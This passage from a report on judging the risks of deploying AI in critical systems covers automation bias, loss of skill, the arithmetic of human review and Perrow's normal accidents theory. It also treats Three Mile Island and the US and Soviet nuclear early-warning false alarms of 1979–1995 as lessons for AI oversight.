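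If the pattern holds for military staff, a short introduction to AI could make some of them trust it too much. It is very uncertain whether it does, because the participants were members of the public and nobody could die from their answers. The study is better evidence that reliance varies with experience than of how often a trained officer would accept a false alarm.

Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, along with an optional chatbot they had secretly set to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Time pressure, payment for correct answers and feedback did not remove the pattern in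 later experiments. So boredom alone does not explain it, though the stakes were still tiny.

Expertise does not seem to be a complete defence either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan to receive either sound advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The doctors had the knowledge they needed to object to the errors, but those who received the flawed advice scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The sample was small, and the doctors worked from written cases rather than with real patients.

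According to the FAA, early training on automation bias may reduce errors of commission among new users, but it is less likely to reduce errors of omission or experts' errors.

### Why the check gets weaker with age

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines the person who is supposed to back it up. Designers automate a task because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand loses the skill to do it, and also loses the feel for the process needed to diagnose a fault. When the automation fails, probably in unusual conditions, the operator has to take over when the job demands more skill than normal.

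Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors may mask the problem because, unlike their successors, they learned to do the work by hand before it was automated. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors*, also published in 1983, described jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Its *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) listed monitoring for unexpected, infrequent events among controllers' weaknesses. Operators of critical systems most often keep a person on duty in case such events occur.

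Recent evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose skill after they start working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the centres adopted AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the figure for examinations done without AI was 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But the fall appeared within a few months, and all the doctors were highly experienced.

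Fading skill also affects the timing test, because a person who is out of practice needs longer to verify a recommendation. A check that takes 50 seconds when an operator installs the system could take two minutes five years later, while the decision is still due in 60 seconds. The FAA anticipates this with a rule that users must be able to take back manual control without relying on skills that automation may have degraded. It also asks designers to base early warnings of failure on the time a user needs to adjust.

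### Signs to look for in the records

The override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers reject, is a good first measure, but a low rate is ambiguous. If reviewers reject 2 of 1,000 recommendations, the AI may be very accurate or the reviewers may have stopped checking. An independent audit of the same recommendations can distinguish these cases. If auditors find that 30 were wrong, the reviewers missed at least 28 errors.

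A high override rate can be a bad sign too. The FAA warns that users who face frequent false alarms tend to ignore them or switch them off. They may then dismiss a real one.

Planted errors give more direct evidence. The operator inserts wrong recommendations into a simulator or a copy of the system, without warning the reviewers, and counts how often they agree. Small drills prove little, because even if reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing at the same confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 errors with no misses. The planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who expect one every few minutes will be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

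An easier check is to look at logs of approval times. If the median approval takes 8 seconds and verification takes 5 minutes, at least half the approvals were given without full verification. An assessor should also ask when staff last ran the process without the AI, and what happened to the last person who refused a recommendation that turned out to be right.

### When a human step makes things worse

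Adding a person does not always make a system safer. In 2002, the crew of an airliner over Überlingen, Germany, received an automatic instruction to climb and a controller's instruction to descend. They obeyed the controller. The other aircraft was descending on its own automatic instruction, and the two collided, killing 71 people. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their automatic instructions.

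Experiments also give some support to automation. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When the AI alone did better than the people alone, adding people tended to reduce performance.

Whether a reviewer helps depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes as well as on their frequency. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The reviewer catches a share $c$ of the wrong recommendations, and mistakenly rejects a share $f$ of the right ones. Let $H$ be the harm when a wrong recommendation goes through, and $L$ the harm when the reviewer rejects a right one. If catching an error costs nothing, review reduces expected harm when

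$$e\,c\,H > (1-e)\,f\,L$$

If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but rejects 2% of its correct recommendations, review raises the overall error rate from 1% to about 2.4%. This makes things worse if a wrong refusal does as much harm as a wrong action. But if a wrong action does 100 times as much harm, the same reviewer cuts expected harm by more than half.

Human approval is therefore most valuable where refusing leaves the system safe, such as when a power line stays as it was for ten more minutes, and it helps least where inaction is also deadly, as when two aircraft are on a collision course or a reactor needs to shut down. These urgent cases are a problem for any general rule that high-risk decisions need a person. That includes the FAA's advice to limit AI to suggestions, if a designer applies it without considering how much time there is to act.

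The argument for less human involvement also has a weakness, because it requires someone to know $e$. Engineers can thoroughly test the fixed rule that triggers a reactor trip. But when an AI system faces a situation unlike its training data, an earlier measurement may be far below the true error rate, and a reviewer with independent information could be the only protection.

But a reviewer who has 60 seconds to do a 5-minute check has a $c$ close to zero for any non-obvious error, and mostly adds delay and mistaken refusals. The operator should either give the reviewer the full five minutes or treat the system as closed-loop control and put hard limits on what it can do.

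## How to judge whether a failure would spread

An AI system's authority limits what it can do directly, but the damage from a mistake also depends on whether it causes other failures. A wrong output may go no further than the first person who reads it, or it may start a cascade, in which each failure causes the next. The best-known theory of why failures spread in some systems comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

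### Perrow's argument

In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Faults can arise in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers therefore add alarms, backups and buffers, which work well against the faults they foresaw. But occasionally two or more small faults interact in a way nobody anticipated, which defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators.

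Interactive complexity is the potential for such surprises. It is high where parts sit close together, share connections or feed back into one another, and where operators have to infer what is going on from indirect readings. Testing can't remove it because there are too many combinations of parts to try. A plant with 1,000 valves, for example, has 499,500 pairs of valves and about 166 million sets of three, though nearly all of these combinations are harmless.

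How tightly a system is coupled determines whether people have time to work out what is wrong. In a tightly coupled system, staff can't pause the process, the steps have a fixed order, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers put in. A loosely coupled system has slack, so staff can pause or improvise. According to *Normal Accidents*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, an unexpected interaction between faults does not cause a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical.

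Perrow concludes that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have prevented by trying harder. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare. He also calls them system accidents, and contrasts them with component failure accidents, which are far more common and preventable. Where a system accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommends abandoning the system, scaling it back or redesigning it.

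### Three Mile Island

*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes how the faults combined. A faulty check valve let water into the equipment that purified the plant's feedwater, which probably started the accident. Two other valves were still closed after a routine test. Then a relief valve stuck open, and coolant escaped from the reactor. A control room indicator suggested that the relief valve was closed because it registered the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position. Operators might have noticed the leak from readings on the drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so those readings were already unreliable.

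Emergency pumps came on and injected water. Pressure was low in the core but high and rising in the pressurizer, a vessel that regulates the reactor's pressure. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core. The operators had learned to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, because that could damage the system, so they cut the injection to about half, which left the core without enough cooling. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off, and at one point the computer printout was an hour and a half behind. More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

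By his count, the accident resulted from four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. The design also gave them very little time, because the plant's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two competing designs.

As a remedy, the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, told plants to keep the emergency injection running. The new instructions also proved dangerous when another plant followed them several months later, and the builder went back to instructions closer to the old ones.

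### Where different systems fall

Perrow charted many kinds of system by their complexity and coupling. Four of them show the range.

| System | Interactions | Coupling | What happens when a part fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | Linear | Loose | Staff can see the fault, and it does not combine unexpectedly with faults elsewhere |
| Dam | Linear | Tight | Engineers can understand the failure but may be unable to isolate it |
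| University | Complex | Loose | The effects may be surprising, but staff can find a substitute or reverse a decision |
| Nuclear plant | Complex | Tight | Faults can combine in baffling ways and spread before anyone understands them |

Designers can change a system's position on the chart. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how air traffic control deliberately loosens its coupling. It divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it causes an accident.

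Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, added AI to the chart. They rated the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, and expected future AI to be both complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. A general rating for AI is not much use to an assessor, because the same model might be harmless when it drafts letters and dangerous when it controls a chemical plant. The assessor should rate the whole system in which the model is used.

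### Questions to ask about a deployment

Suppose a water company lets an AI model set the chlorine dose for a city's drinking water. An assessor should find out what else uses the model's output. If only the accounts department gets a copy, an error there does little harm. But if the quality alarm relies on the same estimate as the dosing pumps, one bad estimate could send unsafe water into the pipes without setting off the alarm. An update may also change whether a failure would spread. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting any AI agent after it is updated, because a new model version can change how a whole group of agents behaves.

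The layout of a water system largely determines how long staff have to act before the harm is irreversible. If treated water spends six hours in a reservoir before it reaches homes, they have up to six hours to catch a bad dose, but they may have only minutes if it goes straight into the mains.

Substitutes such as a second treatment works, stored water or manual dosing can give the company more time, but manual dosing counts only if the people on duty have practised it recently. The assessor should also check whether the substitute has enough capacity, since a second works that can supply only a tenth of the city would cover the hospitals and perhaps nobody else.

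Somebody must be able to stop the system without first asking the AI or a distant manager. Perrow argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex have conflicting needs. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but complexity calls for local control, because the people nearest a fault are best placed to understand it. Aircraft carriers partly resolve this conflict by letting even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing, but not order one to go ahead. The water company could similarly let any shift worker switch to a fixed, safe dose, but let only a supervisor return control to the AI. This works wherever stopping is safe, which is often but not always the case.

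The last thing to check is whether the backup shares data or software with the system it backs up. If it does, one cause can disable both, which is called a common-mode failure. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), give the example of eight F-22 fighter jets that lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications because of a software fault when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Flying as a group gave them no protection because all eight ran the same code.

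A backup can lose most of its value if even a small share of its failures have the same cause as the main system's. If two systems each fail in one of every 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times as often. With AI, a single company may find it hard to see what its systems share. Thapa and colleagues include datasets, model weights, cloud services and update channels in the AI supply chain, and note that a compromise there could affect otherwise unconnected organisations. An accidental error in a shared update could do the same.

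### Calculating the time margin

The time margin is the time before harm becomes irreversible, minus the time people need to stop it. Let $T_h$ be the time until the harm is irreversible, and let $t_n$, $t_d$ and $t_a$ be the times people need to notice the fault, diagnose it and act. The margin is

$$M = T_h - (t_n + t_d + t_a)$$

Suppose a fault becomes irreversible in 10 minutes, and staff need 2 minutes to notice it, 6 to diagnose it and 4 to act. They need 12 minutes, so they are 2 minutes late. If an AI system diagnoses the fault in 1 minute, they need only 7 and have 3 to spare. The AI has loosened the coupling by giving staff this slack.

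They keep the 3 minutes only if they trust the diagnosis without checking it. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, the total is 12 minutes again and they are 2 minutes late, as they were without the AI.

An AI that acts at once can do even better when it is right. If it notices the fault in 2 minutes, diagnoses it in 1 and then acts immediately, there are 7 minutes to spare. But suppose it is wrong and shuts a valve that was keeping the process safe, which makes the harm irreversible 3 minutes later. People still need 12 minutes to notice, diagnose and act, so they are 9 minutes too late. They may need even longer, because they have to work out what the AI did as well as what originally went wrong.

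| Arrangement | Time until irreversible | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10 min | 12 min | 2 min late |
| AI diagnoses, people act without checking | 10 min | 7 min | 3 min to spare |
| AI diagnoses, people check and act | 10 min | 12 min | 2 min late |
| AI acts at once and is right | 10 min | 3 min | 7 min to spare |
| AI acts at once and is wrong | 3 min | 12 min | 9 min late |

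The value of the last arrangement depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether designers can slow the effects of its actions. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen between a language model and a car's controls. This would loosen the coupling, without tightening it elsewhere, if the driver had time to think. Limiting how far the AI can move a valve in one minute would also help, and would not depend on anyone's attention. Without such limits, automated systems can act faster than their supervisors can respond, as trading programs did in the 2010 US market crash and as sometimes happens in grid cascades.

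The times should come from drills on an ordinary night shift, since manuals tend to describe alert staff handling one fault at a time. Averages can also mislead, because a team that needs 7 minutes on average may need 11 on a bad night, which would be too late.

### How well the theory predicts accidents

Perrow claimed that some accidents are inevitable, but this doesn't tell us how soon to expect them. Over ten years, a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year has about a 1% chance of having one, while 100 such systems, if independent, have about a 63% chance of at least one. An accident is inevitable in both cases if the systems run for long enough. In 1981 Perrow did predict about 16 more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States over the next five years, but he extrapolated that number from the industry's record rather than measuring complexity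 or coupling.

In the 2001 article, Perrow wrote that several disasters after the book, including Chernobyl, the chemical leak at Bhopal, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues, however, write that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. If Perrow is right, an assessor who looked only for complexity and tight coupling could have missed the causes of several of the worst accidents of the 1980s.

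Perrow also learned from Bhopal how much has to go wrong for an accident to become a catastrophe. The US government counted 17 domestic chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal. None was, because the wind, the nearby population or some other condition was different. So even a serious failure is weak evidence that many people will die, and we can't conclude much about a system's safety from the fact that it hasn't had a catastrophe.

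The year 2000 computer bug is a better test of how far failures spread. Cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow called this very reassuring and concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to each other. Enormous repair efforts and a watchful public make the test less conclusive, but it is still a reason to ask for evidence when somebody claims that an AI failure in one sector would bring down the others.

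Perrow cites one study, by Wolf and Berniker (1999), that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported the theory. Measuring them across different industries is harder. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both Perrow and his main opponents for ambiguity about key concepts. Perrow's 1981 article treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as the same thing, and he made them separate axes only later. Two careful assessors could easily put the same AI deployment in different corners of the chart.

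### Can good organisations prevent these accidents?

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid management. They attributed the safety of these "high-reliability organisations" to shared safety goals, decentralised decisions within a clear chain of command, constant learning and plenty of redundancy.

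The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate because training was ineffective, organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and group interests and production pressure took priority over safety. Perrow developed the rival theory, so he is not a neutral source, and defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear war. Both theories can explain a record of near misses without a war.

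Dulac and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from comparing different kinds of system. They argue that air traffic control is safe because it is loosely coupled, and that aircraft carriers in peacetime can usually delay or divert a plane. On this view, the high-reliability cases don't show that good management can make a tightly coupled, complex system safe. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the high-reliability tradition, acknowledges that the original researchers studied parts of larger organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations, and that these parts may not represent the whole.

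They also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to a reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, decouple its parts or install an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. None of these requires anyone to foresee every way an accident could begin.

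Another objection is that ordinary management failures explain many accidents that look like system accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued this about Three Mile Island, and Perrow's own account contains good evidence for it. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency injection. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo circulated for months without a decision, and the company sent it out only after the Three Mile Island accident, 19 months after he wrote it. Staff at Three Mile Island had also taken three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service two weeks before the accident and left them out, which violated federal rules.

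Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight, because the US regulator received about 2,000 reports of safety-related events each year. That is a good defence of people who miss a faint warning, but a weaker one when the warning is a very similar accident at another plant. The two explanations are compatible, because better management would probably have prevented this accident, and a more forgiving design would have given poor managers more time to recover.

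In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe how organisations under pressure come to accept small departures from safety rules because nothing bad has happened yet, and they see the same drift at AI companies. They chose their historical cases because each had ended in a well-documented disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift leads to failure. An assessor should still ask an operator how many known faults are awaiting repair and who has the power to stop work until they are fixed.

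### What the theory adds for AI

Bianchi and colleagues argued in 2023 that a normal accident involving AI was only a matter of time, partly because AI models are themselves highly complex. They cited the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an early large language model. But a model that nobody understands may still be part of a simple system. If it sorts fruit and can at worst jam a conveyor, its parameters do not create the kind of complexity that worried Perrow. The parameters matter more when other equipment depends on the model's output, because then nobody can predict which errors will reach that equipment.

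Their observation that few systems connect models to each other is now out of date. *EAIR* (2026) examines company systems made up of several language-model agents, focusing on the points where one agent hands work to another. It names normal accidents among the ideas that anticipated its risk categories, and cites research in which information changed as agents passed it on. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that bad behaviour can spread faster when agents are very similar and closely connected. A second agent is therefore a weak check on the first if both run on the same model.

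Failures of this kind can happen without any part breaking. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed after its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. The software took these as a sign of landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software had both worked as designed. Testing each AI agent separately would miss the same kind of problem, so an operator needs to test the agents together with the equipment and people around them.

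In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) proposes that people and AI in high-risk work should together function as a high-reliability organisation. But the organisations in the original studies had nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations, which nobody has of a large neural network. Those organisations' habits of reporting near misses and rehearsing emergencies would still be useful. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits an AI system's authority and connections and keeps a way to reverse its actions. This seems safer where knowledge is poor, because it reduces the harm from faults that nobody predicted.

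Perrow's theory is most useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't give the probability of an accident. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence that a failure could begin doesn't show that it would spread or that people would fail to stop it. For the water company, an assessor would need both a map of everything that uses the AI's estimate and the results of a timed drill in which that estimate is wrong.

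## What false alarms in nuclear early warning show

Nuclear early warning comes about as close as any historical case to testing the claim that a few positions account for most of the harm. A handful of installations run it. They have relied on computers since the 1960s and have several times reported attacks that were not happening. None of the alarms below involved modern AI, but the officers on duty had to decide within minutes whether to believe a machine's warning, as they would with an AI warning tool.

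### How often the American system raised the alarm

By 1980 the United States had satellites that detected the heat of a missile's motor and radars that tracked the missile. Something that caused a false reading in a heat sensor was unlikely to cause one in a radar, so staff could check one against the other. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, the Pentagon's command centre, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts.

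Officers assessed doubtful signals in conference calls. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If the threat seemed possible, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference, and the military started measures to protect its forces. The president would join if there was a missile attack conference.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted these calls in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report for the US Senate's Armed Services Committee. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Over those 18 months, four alarms reached a threat assessment conference, and none has ever led to a missile attack conference.

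Two of those four alarms came from real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that William Odom, a White House military aide called about it at four in the morning, wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise included a missile that seemed to be heading for the United States. The other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, began in NORAD's computer system. NORAD told the senators that its equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of this before June 1980.

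### The moon, a test and a chip

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon as it rose over Norway and reported dozens of Soviet missiles. NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Radars of this type gave about 15 minutes of warning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds that people quickly realized the report was false. Neither account explains who first doubted it or on what evidence, so the case illustrates how a sensor can fail but provides very little evidence about how well the checks worked.

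The alarm of 9 November 1979 was far more convincing, because its data came from a simulated Soviet attack. NORAD was running the simulation to test its computers, and it somehow reached the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, which showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how staff at radar sites reported seeing no attack. After six minutes, the satellites had not confirmed one either.

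The National Security Archive calls the popular account of the NORAD false alarm, in which a technician loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander did not know whether to blame a person, a computer or both. His letter to the Air Force chief of staff reports that four months of tests could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980).

Accounts also differ on how soon NORAD's officers doubted the warning. Its briefers, who had an obvious interest in giving a reassuring account, told Senator Hart that they had seen a very high probability of a false alarm almost from the start. But papers that the National Security Archive published in 2020 indicate that eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD had concluded that an "attack was underway".

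In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who links it to the November alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The missile counts fit June slightly better, but neither date is certain.

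The June 1980 alarm began with a test message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a 46-cent chip failed, some of the zeros changed to 2s. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, used declassified papers to reconstruct what followed.

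| Minutes after the first false display | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports all clear |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
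| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers at all the command posts doubted the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the response continued to escalate after NORAD had twice rejected the warning. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, because the officers could have ended the incident much earlier. The conference caused the Pacific Command to launch its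 aircraft.

Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the error, and the error recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages. A software trap that NORAD had installed after the first alarm failed to catch the second. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter in the memo *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system".

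### What the auditors found

The cheap chip did harm only because of how NORAD had designed the message and because NORAD did not check it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, attributes the 1979 and 1980 failures to procedural errors and to too few software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD's staff were best placed to recognise the error, but they could not see it because their own screens never showed the false numbers and they had no display of what NORAD was sending to the other posts.

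The GAO had criticised these computers in 1978. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use a standard type that was not powerful enough for its work, and eight contractors and four contract offices shared responsibility for the project. The Air Force nevertheless accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack reached the live displays. NORAD had also asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarms, it got a separate $16 million test centre.

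Hart and Goldwater blamed slow purchasing rules for the outdated equipment, but the GAO found no evidence for this. NORAD had bought the computers in about the usual time, and the delays came later, while it was putting them into service.

The GAO lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June, apparently by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, places the alarm below that level, which agrees with the senators' count of four.

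### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. The system had entered service only nine months earlier. Its computer classified the launches as an attack and automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the launches did not appear in the satellites' visual picture. Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew the system was unreliable, so he reported a false alarm. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

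The visual picture was only partly independent evidence because it came from the same satellites as the alarm. Petrov's strongest reason for doubting the alarm was arguably his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the computer did not have.

The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* page repeats the popular view that his decision prevented a mistaken nuclear attack on the United States and its allies. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks this very unlikely. Three higher command centres stood between Petrov and a launch decision, and staff there would probably have recognised the error without him. Even if they had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving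 that order. Soviet planners had chosen to absorb a first strike before retaliating, partly because their radars would detect incoming missiles too late for anything else.

Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, disagreed. In a remark quoted in Wikipedia's article *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate. Podvig's view is better supported because it rests on how the command system worked, though he acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available. Petrov made a good judgement under pressure, and his report helped his superiors reach the right answer, but he was probably not the only safeguard against a software error starting a nuclear war.

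A real rocket set off the alarm of 25 January 1995. Norwegian scientists had launched a Black Brant XII to study the upper atmosphere, and a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any that had flown from that site before.

The next day President Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects a Russian president to the command system. Podvig doubts it. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the launch, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Nobody has reliably established who first doubted the alarm, or how many minutes Russia's leaders would have had if they had believed it. The evidence shows only that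 the radar raised an alarm and that word of it reached a command centre in Moscow, although people often describe the incident as the closest Russia has come to launching its missiles.

### Why almost every alarm is false

Because nuclear attacks are extremely rare, even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Let $p$ be the chance of an attack on a given day, $d$ the chance that the system detects a real attack, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is real is

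$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. About 0.1% of its alarms are then real. These numbers are invented, but nearly all alarms would also be false with any plausible peacetime numbers.

Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the share of alarms that are real to only about 1%. False alarms then occur once in 27 years, so an officer could serve a whole career without seeing one. Podvig thinks that Soviet operators' low opinion of their equipment helped them dismiss false alarms. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent a combat alert order to about thirty Soviet missile command centres, and only one obeyed it. A machine-learning filter that made alarms rarer could weaken the doubt that served as a safeguard.

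However, unreliable equipment is a poor safeguard. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one.

The same alarm also means something different in a crisis, when an attack is more likely.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000 days | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 10,000 days | 1% |
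| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 1,000 days | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 days | 91% |

When international tensions are low, officers who dismiss an alarm are usually right, even if their reasoning is poor. In a severe crisis, they would have much better reason to believe an alarm, so a false one would be more dangerous.

A second, independent sensor makes it much easier to tell a false alarm from a real attack. Suppose the first system in the example raises an alarm in peacetime, and a second with the same error rates stays silent. The chance of a real attack falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. If the second system also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 50%, so even two independent alarms would not confirm an attack.

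In June 1980, the displays at SAC, the Pentagon and the reserve centre all took their false numbers from one minicomputer at NORAD, so they were not independent. The officers had reason to doubt the warning because the chip's errors were random, the displays disagreed and the sensors detected no missiles. If a fault had sent the same believable number to every post, only the sensors would have given them reason for doubt.

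### Extreme risk or working safeguards?

One reading of this record is that a few installations carried an extreme risk. False warnings from a single minicomputer sent bomber crews to their aircraft twice in four days, and the GAO wrote that the warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". No measure of how widely Americans used computers would have revealed this danger.

After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1985 the GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

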